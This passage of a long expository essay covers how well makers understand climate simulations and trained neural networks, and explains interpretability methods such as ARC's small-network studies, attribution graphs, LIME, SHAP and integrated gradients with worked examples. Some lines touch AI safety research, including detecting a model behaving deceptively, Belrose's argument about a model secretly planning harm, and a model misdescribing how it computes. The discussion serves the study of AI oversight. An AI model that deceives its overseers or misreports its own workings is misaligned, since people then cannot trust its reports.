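Three of the four models that shared an ancestor also used the same scheme for convection, the rising of warm, moist air. Sengupta and Boyle, who compared the models in 1997, thought this scheme might dominate the pattern of errors, but it didn't. Differences in how the models handled land and radiation seemed to matter more. I find it reassuring that the method could produce a result its users hadn't expected.

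O'Loughlin also objects that Lenhard and Winsberg make an argument about individual models but take their examples from projects that compared dozens. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which began in 1989, had 31 participating groups, and its reviewers conceded that it had revealed errors they couldn't explain. The models differed in many ways at once, and nobody could rerun all of them hundreds of times. Scientists might have failed to explain the disagreements even if each group had understood its own model perfectly.

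These replies refute the claim that tracing errors is impossible. They are much weaker against Lenhard and Winsberg's other claim, that tracing errors is extremely difficult, and the nearly 300 runs of CESM2 somewhat support that claim.

O'Loughlin and colleagues offer a more useful vocabulary for what scientists gain from such work:

- *Instrumental understanding* is knowing how well a model performed on a test, such as its error rate.
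- *Statistical understanding* is being able to make sense of a model's results by relating its inputs to its outputs.
- *Component-level understanding* is being able to point to a part of the model as the reason it went wrong or worked well.

Changing an input and watching the output gives statistical understanding. The CESM2 scientists went further when they swapped the microphysics scheme, because they knew what that part of the model did. O'Loughlin and colleagues say component-level understanding comes in degrees and doesn't mean understanding everything a model does. They also acknowledge that a well-established statistical relationship can be more valuable than knowing how one component works, since much of a model's behaviour comes from interactions.

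### Bad software or limited minds?

In *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, Julian Newman argues that simulations are opaque because their developers failed to adopt good software engineering practice, not because of human limits. Shortcuts create "technical debt", which is extra work for whoever maintains the code later. Newman sees the holism that troubles Lenhard and Winsberg as one form of this debt.

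Newman is probably right about the kludges and some of the entrenchment. Modellers can document their fixes, and O'Loughlin notes that they sometimes rewrite large amounts of code. But better code would still have to let clouds and oceans affect each other, as they do in the real climate, and estimate what happens inside a cell.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, add that good software engineering practice creates some opacity. Engineers deliberately hide details that matter at one level of a program from people working at another. This makes a large program manageable by letting each person ignore most of it.

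### What a team knows together

Dividing the work among specialists makes it harder to say whether "the makers" understand a model. O'Loughlin says that no individual on the development team fully knows how a state-of-the-art climate model was designed, tuned and tested. When the field was small, a scientist could claim to know a whole model and compare it with a colleague's in conversation, but building one now takes specialists from many fields.

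Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues, whom O'Loughlin cites, argue that scientists at one institution can still collectively learn what their model does and why by repeatedly running it, comparing the results with observations and changing something. Each person concentrates on a different aspect, so a cloud specialist and an ocean specialist may together be able to explain a result that neither could explain alone. One scientist's bafflement therefore doesn't show that nobody understands the model. But if a team divides its knowledge by component, there may be nobody who understands how the components interact, which is what worried Lenhard and Winsberg.

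People who work with the whole model learn something about how its parts interact. In Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker (2020), *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling*, Lenhard says modellers often acquire "a feel" for which adjustments will produce which behaviour, much like technicians tuning machines. He calls this pragmatic understanding and considers it weaker than being able to derive the behaviour from principles. It is closest to being able to predict a model's outputs from long experience, and it may not help much under conditions nobody has tried.

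Simpler models can help scientists understand complex ones. *The strategy of model building in climate science* (2020) describes the most advanced climate models as incomprehensible to human modellers, and recommends comparing them systematically with models at other levels of complexity. A scientist who sees the same behaviour in a complex model and a simple one has a candidate explanation for it. Lenhard is less hopeful that understanding small models will lead to understanding large ones, again because simulations tend to become less modular as they grow.

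### Trusting a model without following it

Durán and Formanek accept that people can't survey all the steps of a simulation, but argue that they can still be justified in believing its result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. This view, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory of knowledge by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If the machine is reliable and still at hand, the next cup will probably be good too.

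They list four grounds for thinking a simulation reliable. Scientists can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its output against measurements, check whether differently built models agree, consider how well the techniques have worked before, and draw on expert judgement. Ajelli and colleagues compared differently built models by simulating an epidemic in Italy with two of them, one representing individual people and the other representing populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second had 5 to 10 per cent more of the population falling ill.

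None of this makes the simulation less opaque. Beisbart criticises Durán and Formanek for treating validation as a solution to opacity, when showing that a model matches the world does little to help anyone follow its calculations. Durán and Formanek's theory works better as an account of trust, but they require reasons for relying on each of the four grounds and admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

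A more serious difficulty is that a record of success covers only the conditions in which it was achieved. Durán and Formanek say that a process reliable in one situation is likely to be reliable in a similar one. But a much warmer world may not be similar enough, and nobody can yet check projections against measurements from the end of this century. They concede that data are scarce in climate science and that its simulations depend largely on expert knowledge for their justification, yet they call expert knowledge alone a rather weak source of reliability for most simulations.

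Scientists found the fault in CESM2 only when they simulated a climate far from today's. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe a similar result from Beucler and colleagues, who trained three neural networks to imitate convection on a simulated planet covered in ocean. The network with no physical constraints did best in a climate like that of its training data. In a climate 4 °C warmer, it did worse than the other two, which the researchers had designed or trained to respect laws such as the conservation of energy.

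Anyone choosing between those networks by their accuracy in the original climate would have picked the wrong one for the warmer world. Knowing that energy is conserved at any temperature gave a reason to choose differently. Climate scientists have the same kind of reason to trust the basic fluid equations in a warmer world, but they have less reason to trust a cloud scheme they tuned to the current climate.

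## Trained neural networks: what their makers know and do not know

The scientists who traced CESM2's fault to its cloud microphysics could swap that scheme because someone had written it, named it and kept the old version. A trained neural network has no parts like that. Its makers know how they produced it and can read every number in it, but nobody decided how those numbers should work together.

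### The recipe and the result

Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, lists what makers definitely know. They know the architecture, which is basically a stack of matrices (grids of numbers). They know the objective, which for a language model is to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. They know what data they used. And they know the training method, gradient descent, which starts from random parameters, measures the network's error L on some examples, and changes each parameter w slightly to reduce it:

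new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as the parameter changes, and η is a small step size. The formula gives only a direction in which to change each parameter. After trillions of word predictions, the makers have a set of parameters that works but no record of what any of them is for.

Gyges gives the example of asking a language model for a poem about bees. The model wrote a poem because someone asked for one, and it could write about bees because its training data contained plenty about them. But Gyges has no idea how the matrices produced those particular lines.

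Knowing that a network does a task well often doesn't tell its makers how it does it, because the same task can be done in different ways. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes experiments in which small networks learned clock arithmetic, where 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. A 2022 study found that such networks turned the numbers into angles and added the angles. Further experiments found a surprising diversity of solutions, even to problems this simple.

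Researchers therefore study networks by experiment, much as biologists study organisms. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) develops this analogy at length. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a network's internal numbers to work out the procedure it has learned.

### Is knowing the parts and the purpose enough?

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents information and what steps it takes. The implementation level covers the physical or mathematical parts that carry out those steps.

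Suppose a network is trained to find the second-largest number in a list. Its makers know the task, which describes the network at the computational level, and the matrices, which are its implementation. They do not know how it works at the algorithmic level, where it might keep track of the two largest numbers so far, compare every pair, or do something that no programmer would think of.

Some researchers dispute that anything important is missing. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) call it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to claim that nobody knows how these networks work. They argue that because people designed and built the networks, people know their structure, their purpose and which function they are supposed to approximate. They also ask what changes with thousands of units if people already understand how a single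 unit works.

Even three connected units can follow a rule that no single unit can. Consider the rule "yes if exactly one of two inputs is on". Suppose a unit outputs yes when the sum of the weights of the inputs that are on, w₁ and w₂, reaches a cut-off c. To output no when neither input is on, c must be above 0. To output yes when either is on alone, both w₁ and w₂ must reach c. But then w₁ + w₂ also reaches c, so the unit wrongly outputs yes when both are on. Three units connected in two layers can follow the rule. Someone who understands one unit perfectly still has to work out what a group of them does, which takes a minute for three units but which nobody has managed for billions.

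*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the mistake of treating a correct low-level description as an explanation. Saying that a language model multiplies matrices is correct, but it doesn't explain the model's behavior, because all language models multiply matrices, including ones that behave completely differently.

I think Guest and colleagues are right that "understanding" isn't a technical term in this debate and that people use the mystery to sell products. They also correctly point out that systems from pendulums to databases behave in ways nobody can predict or control, so unpredictability alone can't show that experts don't understand networks. But their list of what people know covers only the top and bottom of Marr's three levels. It omits the middle level, the procedure, which the makers say they don't know.

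### Full access to the numbers

Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, challenged the phrase "black box" on different grounds. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Belrose argued that neural networks are white boxes because their makers have "full read-write access to their internals".

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Scanners pick up only coarse traces of their activity, such as blood flow, and electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of them. Parents and teachers have to shape children from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments. The makers of a neural network, by contrast, can use an algorithm called backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, a measure of the network's error (∂L/∂w). They can then adjust all the parameters to reduce the loss,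 a process called gradient descent. Belrose even claimed that if an AI were secretly planning to kill its user, gradient descent would almost surely make this less likely, because it favours simple solutions that perform well and planning a murder doesn't improve performance.

Belrose and Quintin Pope repeated the argument in a joint essay, *AI is easy to control*. One reply, *Quick takes on AI is easy to control*, objected that there is a "huge gap" between having a network's weights and understanding how it works internally. One of the essay's authors answered that this missed the point, which was that people control a system better when they can optimize its internals directly, even if they have no idea how it works. The author said this point had almost nothing to do with interpretability.

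Steven Byrnes, tired of the argument over whether to call language models black boxes, proposed two statements that both sides should accept in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). The first is that if a language model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain in a satisfying, intuitive way why it didn't output "banana", whereas an aeroplane's designers could usually explain an odd tendency to pitch left much faster. The second is that anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations (the values its internal parts take on a given input) and perform gradient descent on it, which nobody can do even to a mouse's brain.

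Both statements are correct, and together they show that the ability to change a system is separate from understanding it. In an online exchange with Belrose, a critic gave the example of a simple thermostat with a broken dial, which can't be adjusted even though anyone can learn how it works in half a minute.

It is harder to tell whether being able to adjust a network easily is enough to control it. Gradient descent changes behaviour that affects the error on the training examples. Lipton's pneumonia model would have kept its dangerous rule about asthma however long it was trained this way, because the rule improved its predictions. Rare failures pose a similar problem, because a failure that never occurs in training adds nothing to the training error.

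### Networks with ten, 32 and 432 parameters

If size were the only obstacle, researchers should be able to understand a very small network completely. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, tested this with networks of 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes three of them, which ARC trained on the second-largest-number task.

Each network reads a list of n numbers one at a time and keeps d internal values, called hidden neurons. At every step it combines the old hidden values h with the new number x:

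new h = max(0, A·h + b·x)

Here A is a d-by-d matrix, b is a list of d weights, and max(0, …) replaces negative values with zero. After the network reads the last number, a third matrix turns the hidden values into n scores, one for each position in the list. The position with the highest score is the network's answer. The network therefore has d² + d + nd parameters, or 10 in the smallest case, with two hidden neurons and a list of two numbers.

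In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. After studying the trained network, ARC built a perfect version by hand in which every parameter is 1 or −1. It works like this for a list x₀, x₁:

- After both numbers, the first neuron holds max(0, x₁ − x₀) and the second holds max(0, x₀ − x₁).
- The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for the second position is the reverse.

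For the list 3, 5, the neurons end at 2 and 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, which holds the 3.

The trained network does nearly the same thing, and the researchers could quantify the difference. Each neuron's output is either positive or zero, and as long as the same neurons are positive, the network is a linear formula. The difference between its two scores is always a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, but the values of a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions of the plane the input falls in. In four regions, the coefficients guarantee a correct answer. In the other two, which contain the line x₀ = x₁, the answer is right everywhere only if a₀ and a₁ are equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048.

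The network therefore switches its answer along a line slightly off the true one, and makes mistakes in the two thin wedges between the lines. Together the wedges span about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, and the test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the network should be wrong about once in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 lists. This is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

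That is about as good as an explanation of a network gets. With it, a person knows what the network does on every input, which inputs it gets wrong, and why it gets so few wrong.

#### Two tests of an explanation

ARC wanted a stricter test of understanding than the feeling of having understood, so it judges an explanation by what someone can predict with it. A good explanation of an accurate network should let someone calculate the network's accuracy from its structure, without running it on many examples. ARC calls such a calculation a mechanistic estimate.

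*Error against compute* compares the estimate with the obvious alternative, which is to try the network on random inputs and count the correct answers. If the true accuracy is p, the mean squared error of this count after N trials is

p(1 − p)/N

For a network that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, estimating its accuracy from 10,000 trials gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. An explanation passes if its estimate is at least as accurate for the same amount of computing. One estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding random noise to the network's weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions. For the 10-parameter network, a handful of operations replaced tens of thousands of trials.

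*Surprise accounting* asks how much an explanation leaves to coincidence, measured in bits. If a researcher checks something that could equally have gone either way, and it goes the way the explanation needs, that costs one bit. Any surprise left in the accuracy itself, once the explanation is in hand, goes on the bill as well. For the 10-parameter network the bill is:

| What the researchers checked | Cost in bits |
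|---|---|
| The signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of four exceeds 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients match to one part in 2,048 in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC counts this as full understanding if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network, which roughly measures how unlikely randomly picked parameters would be to do as well. Forty bits is plausibly about right, because training probably had to push those coefficients close together.

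The second test rules out explaining these networks by listing their linear regions and checking them one by one. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the list soon takes more bits to store than the weights do.

#### Where the explanations run out

The 32-parameter network has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Even at this size, it has too many regions to list one by one, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to cover several at once. Their estimate was about as efficient as random trials. They think they "more-or-less" understand this network, though they are less sure about it than about the smaller one. They also used their analysis to build a version by hand that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

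The next network they studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, and takes a list of ten numbers as input. It is 95.3 per cent accurate, but they do not fully understand it.

They did get some way. Neurons 2 and 4 form a small circuit that hardly depends on the other neurons. At each step, neuron 2 takes on the sum of the two old values, and neuron 4 takes on the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. With the numbers 2, 5 and 3, this gives:

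| New number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The sum is the largest number so far. Neurons 6, 7 and 1 build on this circuit. Neuron 6, for instance, holds the largest number so far (ignoring the second-latest one) minus the latest number. Such values would be useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and then the new maximum is the second-largest.

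Even this partial account helps identify inputs on which the network might fail. Neurons 2 and 4 start at zero and can't go below it, so on a list with no positive numbers they stay at about zero and carry no information. If a list has ten random numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, all ten will be negative in about one list in 1,024. Whether the network gets those lists wrong depends on the other neurons, though, and most of the remaining 11 have dense connections that the researchers couldn't untangle. Small errors in the approximate descriptions also build up as the neurons get more complicated.

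ARC again built a network by hand that was 99 per cent accurate, but it used 22 neurons, while the trained network uses 16. The researchers couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the one they had built. A person can evidently know a good way to solve a problem without knowing how a particular network solves it.

This network is transparent by Lipton's test of simulatability, because a patient person could derive any of its answers by hand. Processing one list takes 2,880 multiplications, or 48 minutes at one per second. That person would still not know why the network is right 95.3 per cent of the time.

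ARC issued a public challenge to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as random trials do. Martin Keane responded on LessWrong, apparently working on the same network, and found a formula that gives the final state once it is known which neurons are at zero at each step. Keane also found that setting every input except the two largest to zero raised the accuracy to 100 per cent, which suggests that the smaller inputs interfere with a procedure that otherwise works. But Keane was unsure whether the work followed the brief, and wrote that there was "definitely more to the picture".

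ARC's standard is demanding, and a person who has found the running maximum arguably already understands a fair amount. Still, given this result, it is hard to blame the makers' ignorance only on models having billions of parameters.

### Changing the inside of a large model

Researchers who study large language models have mostly given up on trying to explain everything and instead look for the causes of particular behaviours. Their main tool is intervention, in which they alter one internal part of the model and see what happens to the output.

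Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes two basic ways to edit a trained network. Researchers can edit a parameter, which changes the model for every later input, or an activation, which changes one internal value during a single run. They can also record activations while the model processes one prompt and paste them into its processing of another, and they have used this method to find where a model stores certain facts.

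A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers often work with features, which are patterns of activity that they extract with a separate method. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the company's model Claude that became active when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed its value at a high level, the model brought up the bridge whether or not it made sense to. Gyges takes this as good evidence that the feature does what the researchers think it does. I agree that it shows the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but it would take further experiments to show that the feature is the only or usual cause of such talk.

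Attribution graphs, which Anthropic published in 2025, describe how many features combine to produce one output. Researchers first train a substitute that imitates some of the model's layers using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then run one prompt through it, keeping the attention pattern, which governs how information moves between words, fixed. They also add correction terms so that the substitute exactly reproduces the model's output on that prompt. With these fixed, the features affect one another linearly, so the researchers can calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. Finally, they drop the weak links and group similar features by hand.

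When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the resulting graph includes a group of features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento".

Researchers have used the same method to find a procedure that models use to add two numbers. Their best understanding is that a model represents the numbers as positions on a circle or helix and combines the rotations. According to Gyges, if someone asks the model how it got the answer, its response instead describes carrying digits, as taught in school. So makers can't fill the gap in their knowledge of the model's algorithms by asking it.

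Each graph describes only one prompt. Like San Pedro's shortcut with the pendulum, fixing the attention pattern makes the calculation easy but limits where the result holds. The graph also leaves out why the model attended to the words it did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

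#### Why one intervention can mislead

Altering a feature is also a local perturbation, but it changes a value inside the model, whereas the usual kind changes an input. A researcher compares the output when the feature has its normal value h with the output when it has the value h + δ. The result applies to that prompt, that size of change, and the state of the rest of the model at the time.

Other parts of a network can make the result of switching off one component hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine reports that models often contain several independent groups of components that do exactly the same thing. Suppose two components can each supply a fact, and the output is the larger of their values, max(a, b), with both at 1. Switching off either one alone leaves the output at 1, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though switching off both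 takes the output to 0.

When researchers deactivate part of a model, other components sometimes change their behaviour and start doing its work, which researchers call self-repair. Researchers have also sometimes changed a model's answers about a concept by editing a different place from the one where they had strong evidence the concept was stored. A successful edit therefore doesn't always reveal where the model stores the information.

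### Full explanations or useful ones

Given results like these, interpretability researchers disagree about what to aim for. Some want to reverse-engineer networks completely, or close to it. Others want findings that help with a specific problem, such as detecting that a model is behaving deceptively, even if most of the model stays unexplained. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in late 2025 that it had moved from the ambitious aim to the pragmatic one.

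A partial explanation of a network puts no limit on what the unexplained part might do, which is the case for seeking a full one. Someone who understands five neurons out of 16 can't rule out that the other 11 override them on some inputs. ARC thinks researchers with this aim have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Large language models can easily do the tasks in its collection, so ARC considers understanding these small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large models.

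But the same evidence also supports the pragmatists. If specialists can't fully explain a network with 432 parameters, it makes little sense to wait for a complete account of one with hundreds of billions, and a test that catches one kind of failure is useful now. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey from August 2026, still calls interpreting networks with billions of parameters "an unsolved problem."

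ARC's position doesn't fit neatly on either side, because it wants algorithms that exploit all of a network's structure to estimate quantities people care about, but accepts that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this, since a person might not be able to follow the result. The appeal is clearest for rare events. Suppose a model does something disastrous only when three independent conditions hold, each about once in a million inputs. The disaster then happens about once in 10¹⁸ inputs, so nobody could run enough trials to see it. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an example of this kind needs only about 3 million samples, because someone who knows that the output depends on three independent conditions can estimate the probability of each one separately and multiply. This method relies on knowing that the conditions are independent, which someone would first have to establish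 in a real network.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that estimates average output more efficiently than random trials for wide multilayer networks whose weights are still random. It also proposes training networks on such estimates, which might teach a model to avoid a rare disaster absent from its training examples. So far the method has good guarantees only for networks at the start of training. To extend it to partly trained networks, the paper suggests treating their weights as a mixture of leftover randomness and structure selected by training, but leaves the details to future work.

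## How local perturbation works

Local perturbation needs only the ability to run the model, unlike attribution graphs and ARC's accuracy estimates, which need access to a network's internal numbers. It therefore works in much the same way on a climate simulation, a random forest or a language model on a company's servers.

### Small steps and gradients

Consider the function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₁x₂

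At the input (1, 2) it equals 3. If an investigator raises x₁ by h and leaves x₂ alone, the output becomes 3 + 4h + h². Dividing the change in the output by the change in the input gives a finite difference:

(f(1 + h, 2) − f(1, 2)) / h = 4 + h

As h shrinks towards zero, this approaches 4, the rate at which the output rises with x₁ at that point. The same calculation for x₂ gives 1. The gradient is the list of these rates, here (4, 1), and it predicts the output for nearby inputs:

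f(1 + a, 2 + b) ≈ 3 + 4a + b

If x₁ rises by 0.1, the prediction is 3.40 and the true output is 3.41. If x₁ rises by 3, the prediction is 15 and the true output is 24. The error is the square of the step, so a step 30 times as long makes an error 900 times as large.

The gradient also leaves out interactions. Raising x₁ by 1 adds 5 to the output and raising x₂ by 1 adds 1, but raising both adds 7. The extra 1 comes from the term x₁x₂. Measuring it takes four runs: one with neither input changed, one with each input changed alone, and one with both changed. For a model with 100 inputs, finite differences take 101 runs, and testing every pair takes thousands more. People with access to a neural network's internals can get the gradient with far less computation by using backpropagation, which works for inputs as well as parameters.

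Some models have no useful gradient. Suppose a decision tree lowers a credit score once debt passes $10,000. For someone who owes $9,000, the gradient with respect to debt is zero, although another $1,001 of debt would lower the score. Text has a different problem, because nobody can change a word by an infinitesimal amount. In both cases the investigator has to make larger changes to the input, and usually many of them.

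### LIME, step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a widely used way of doing this, called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). The investigator makes many altered copies of one case, runs the model on all of them and fits a simple formula to the results:

1. Choose features that a person can read. For text, each feature might record whether a particular word is present. For a photograph, it might record whether a patch of similar pixels is visible or greyed out. The model's own inputs may be quite different, such as long lists of numbers that stand for words.
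2. Make altered copies of the case by switching off random selections of features.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a surrogate, usually a weighted sum of a few features, so that errors on the closest copies count most.
6. Read the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation.

For a model that diagnoses flu, the result might be a short list in which "sneeze" and "headache" count towards the diagnosis and "no fatigue" counts against it.

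In symbols, the explanation of the case x is the surrogate g, from a family G of simple models, that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it so that no surrogate can use more than K features. L is the weighted error over the altered copies:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Each z is an altered copy, z′ is the same copy described in readable features, and D is a measure of distance. The width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ from the original gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets 0.02.

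The method is fast for small models. Explaining one prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies. Explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes.

The function above is simple enough to work through by hand. Raising or lowering each input by 0.5 gives four points around (1, 2), all equally far from the centre, so they have equal weight.

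| x₁ | x₂ | Model's output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 5.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The model's output averages 5.25 when x₁ is 1.5 and 1.25 when it is 0.5, so the slope for x₁ is 4. It averages 3.75 when x₂ is 2.5 and 2.75 when it is 1.5, so the slope for x₂ is 1. The best-fitting surrogate is

g = 3.25 + 4(x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 2)

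Four runs have recovered the gradient without calculus. But the surrogate is off by 0.25 at every point, because a weighted sum has no term for the interaction. It is also off by 0.25 at the original input, where it gives 3.25 instead of 3.

Four points at a distance of 3 in each direction also give slopes of 4 and 1, but that surrogate is off by 9 everywhere. So someone who sees only the slopes can't tell a good description from a useless one. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing that estimate with the explanation.

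### The investigator's choices

Gruber and Kopper, in *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, warn that the definition leaves open many choices that can change the answer. Four of them matter most:

- **Features.** Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". Greying out patches one by one can't reveal this rule, since it depends on the tone of the whole picture.
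- **Sampling distribution.** In the toy function, an investigator who only ever raises x₁, and compares 1 with 4, gets a slope of 7 instead of 4. That may be the right number for someone who wants to know the effect of a large increase.
- **Width of the neighbourhood.** A wide neighbourhood lets distant inputs influence the coefficients.
- **Form of the surrogate.** A weighted sum gives each feature one number and turns interactions into error. A small decision tree can represent some interactions, but it gives no slopes.

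Changing the width alone can reverse the sign of an explanation. Kopper's *LIME and Neighborhood* tests LIME on a random forest trained on simulated data with two inputs, one with a wave-shaped effect and one that is pure noise. At one point on a falling stretch of the wave, LIME with a width of 0.08 gave a slope of −4.5, which matched the forest's behaviour there. With a width of 2, it gave an average slope of +0.64 at the same point.

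The wider fit is a fair summary of the overall trend, but it is useless for predicting what a small change would do. A common implementation of LIME sets the default width to the square root of the number of features, or about 1.4 for two inputs. Kopper found that widths of 0.5 and above produced lines describing the whole wave.

Making the neighbourhood as narrow as possible doesn't solve the problem, because only a few altered copies then carry much weight, and the coefficients depend heavily on which copies the computer happened to draw. Gruber notes in *LIME and Sampling* that repeated runs on the same case can therefore disagree.

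In another of Kopper's simulations, an input had a slope of 5 below a threshold and no effect above it. LIME recovered the correct local slope only for widths between about 0.1 and 0.7. Narrower widths gave unstable answers, and wider ones drifted towards the average slope over the whole range. Kopper recommends the smallest width that still gives stable coefficients. This is sensible, but stability is only a substitute for comparing LIME's answers with the true slopes, which Kopper knew and someone explaining a real model usually doesn't.

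### Scores measured from a baseline

LIME's coefficients describe what happens around a case. Another family of methods compares the case with a reference input, or a set of them, called a baseline. The best known is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based on a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The score of input i is

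φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. In effect, the investigator starts from the baseline and reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order. An input's score is the average change in the output when that input is revealed.

With the toy function and a baseline of (0, 0), there are only two orders:

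- Revealing x₁ and then x₂ takes the output from 0 to 1 to 3, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 2.
- Revealing x₂ and then x₁ takes it from 0 to 0 to 3, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets 3.

The averages are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. They add up to 3, the whole difference between the model's outputs for the case and the baseline, whereas LIME's weights are not guaranteed to add up to that difference.

If the baseline is (2, 2), where the output is 8, the scores become −5 and 0. Both results are correct, because the first explains why the output is 3 rather than 0 and the second explains why it is 3 rather than 8. But at (1, 2), raising x₁ increases the output at a rate of 4, even though the score for x₁ is −5. People who read SHAP scores as slopes can therefore get even the direction of an effect wrong.

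Most models can't run with an input missing, so the investigator has to supply values for the unknown inputs. One way is to draw them from a set of baseline cases, ignoring the known inputs, and average the outputs. Another is to draw only values that tend to occur with the known inputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call these the interventional and observational value functions. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the observational version but often approximate it by assuming that the inputs are independent, which gives the interventional one.

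Suppose a model outputs the value of input A, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and input B always has the same value as A in the data. For a case where both are 1, the interventional version gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0. The observational version gives each 0.25, because knowing B is enough to know A. The interventional scores describe the model better because the model never uses B, while the observational scores partly reflect the correlation between A and B in the data.

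Exact SHAP scores require the value of every set of inputs, which is more than a million sets for 20 inputs. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression like LIME's gives the same scores if the weights are

(d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of d, and k is how many inputs the altered copy keeps. For four inputs, a copy that keeps one input gets a weight of 0.25, the same as a copy that keeps three. SHAP is therefore local in the sense that it concerns one case, but it gives no preference to altered copies that resemble that case.

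Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced for neural networks, also start from a baseline, such as a black image. The investigator moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x, calculates the gradient along the way and averages it:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. From (0, 0) to (1, 2), the slope for x₁ grows steadily from 0 to 4 and averages 2. The slope for x₂ grows from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. Multiplying each average slope by the change in its input, 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, gives scores of 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

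Those match the SHAP scores, but the two methods don't always agree. For the function x₁²x₂, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), SHAP gives each input half the credit, but integrated gradients give two thirds to x₁. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum, and according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5 per cent.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. They recommend that anyone who publishes attribution scores also publish the assumptions behind them.

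### Rules and nearest changes

Readers can't tell from a list of scores which other inputs the scores apply to. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME may correctly give "not" a positive weight, and a reader may then wrongly expect "not" to be positive in a sentence containing "not good".

The inventors of LIME proposed a method that avoids this. An anchor, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define it, is a rule A that holds for the case x and nearly settles the model's answer:

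P( f(z) = f(x), given that A holds for z ) ≥ τ

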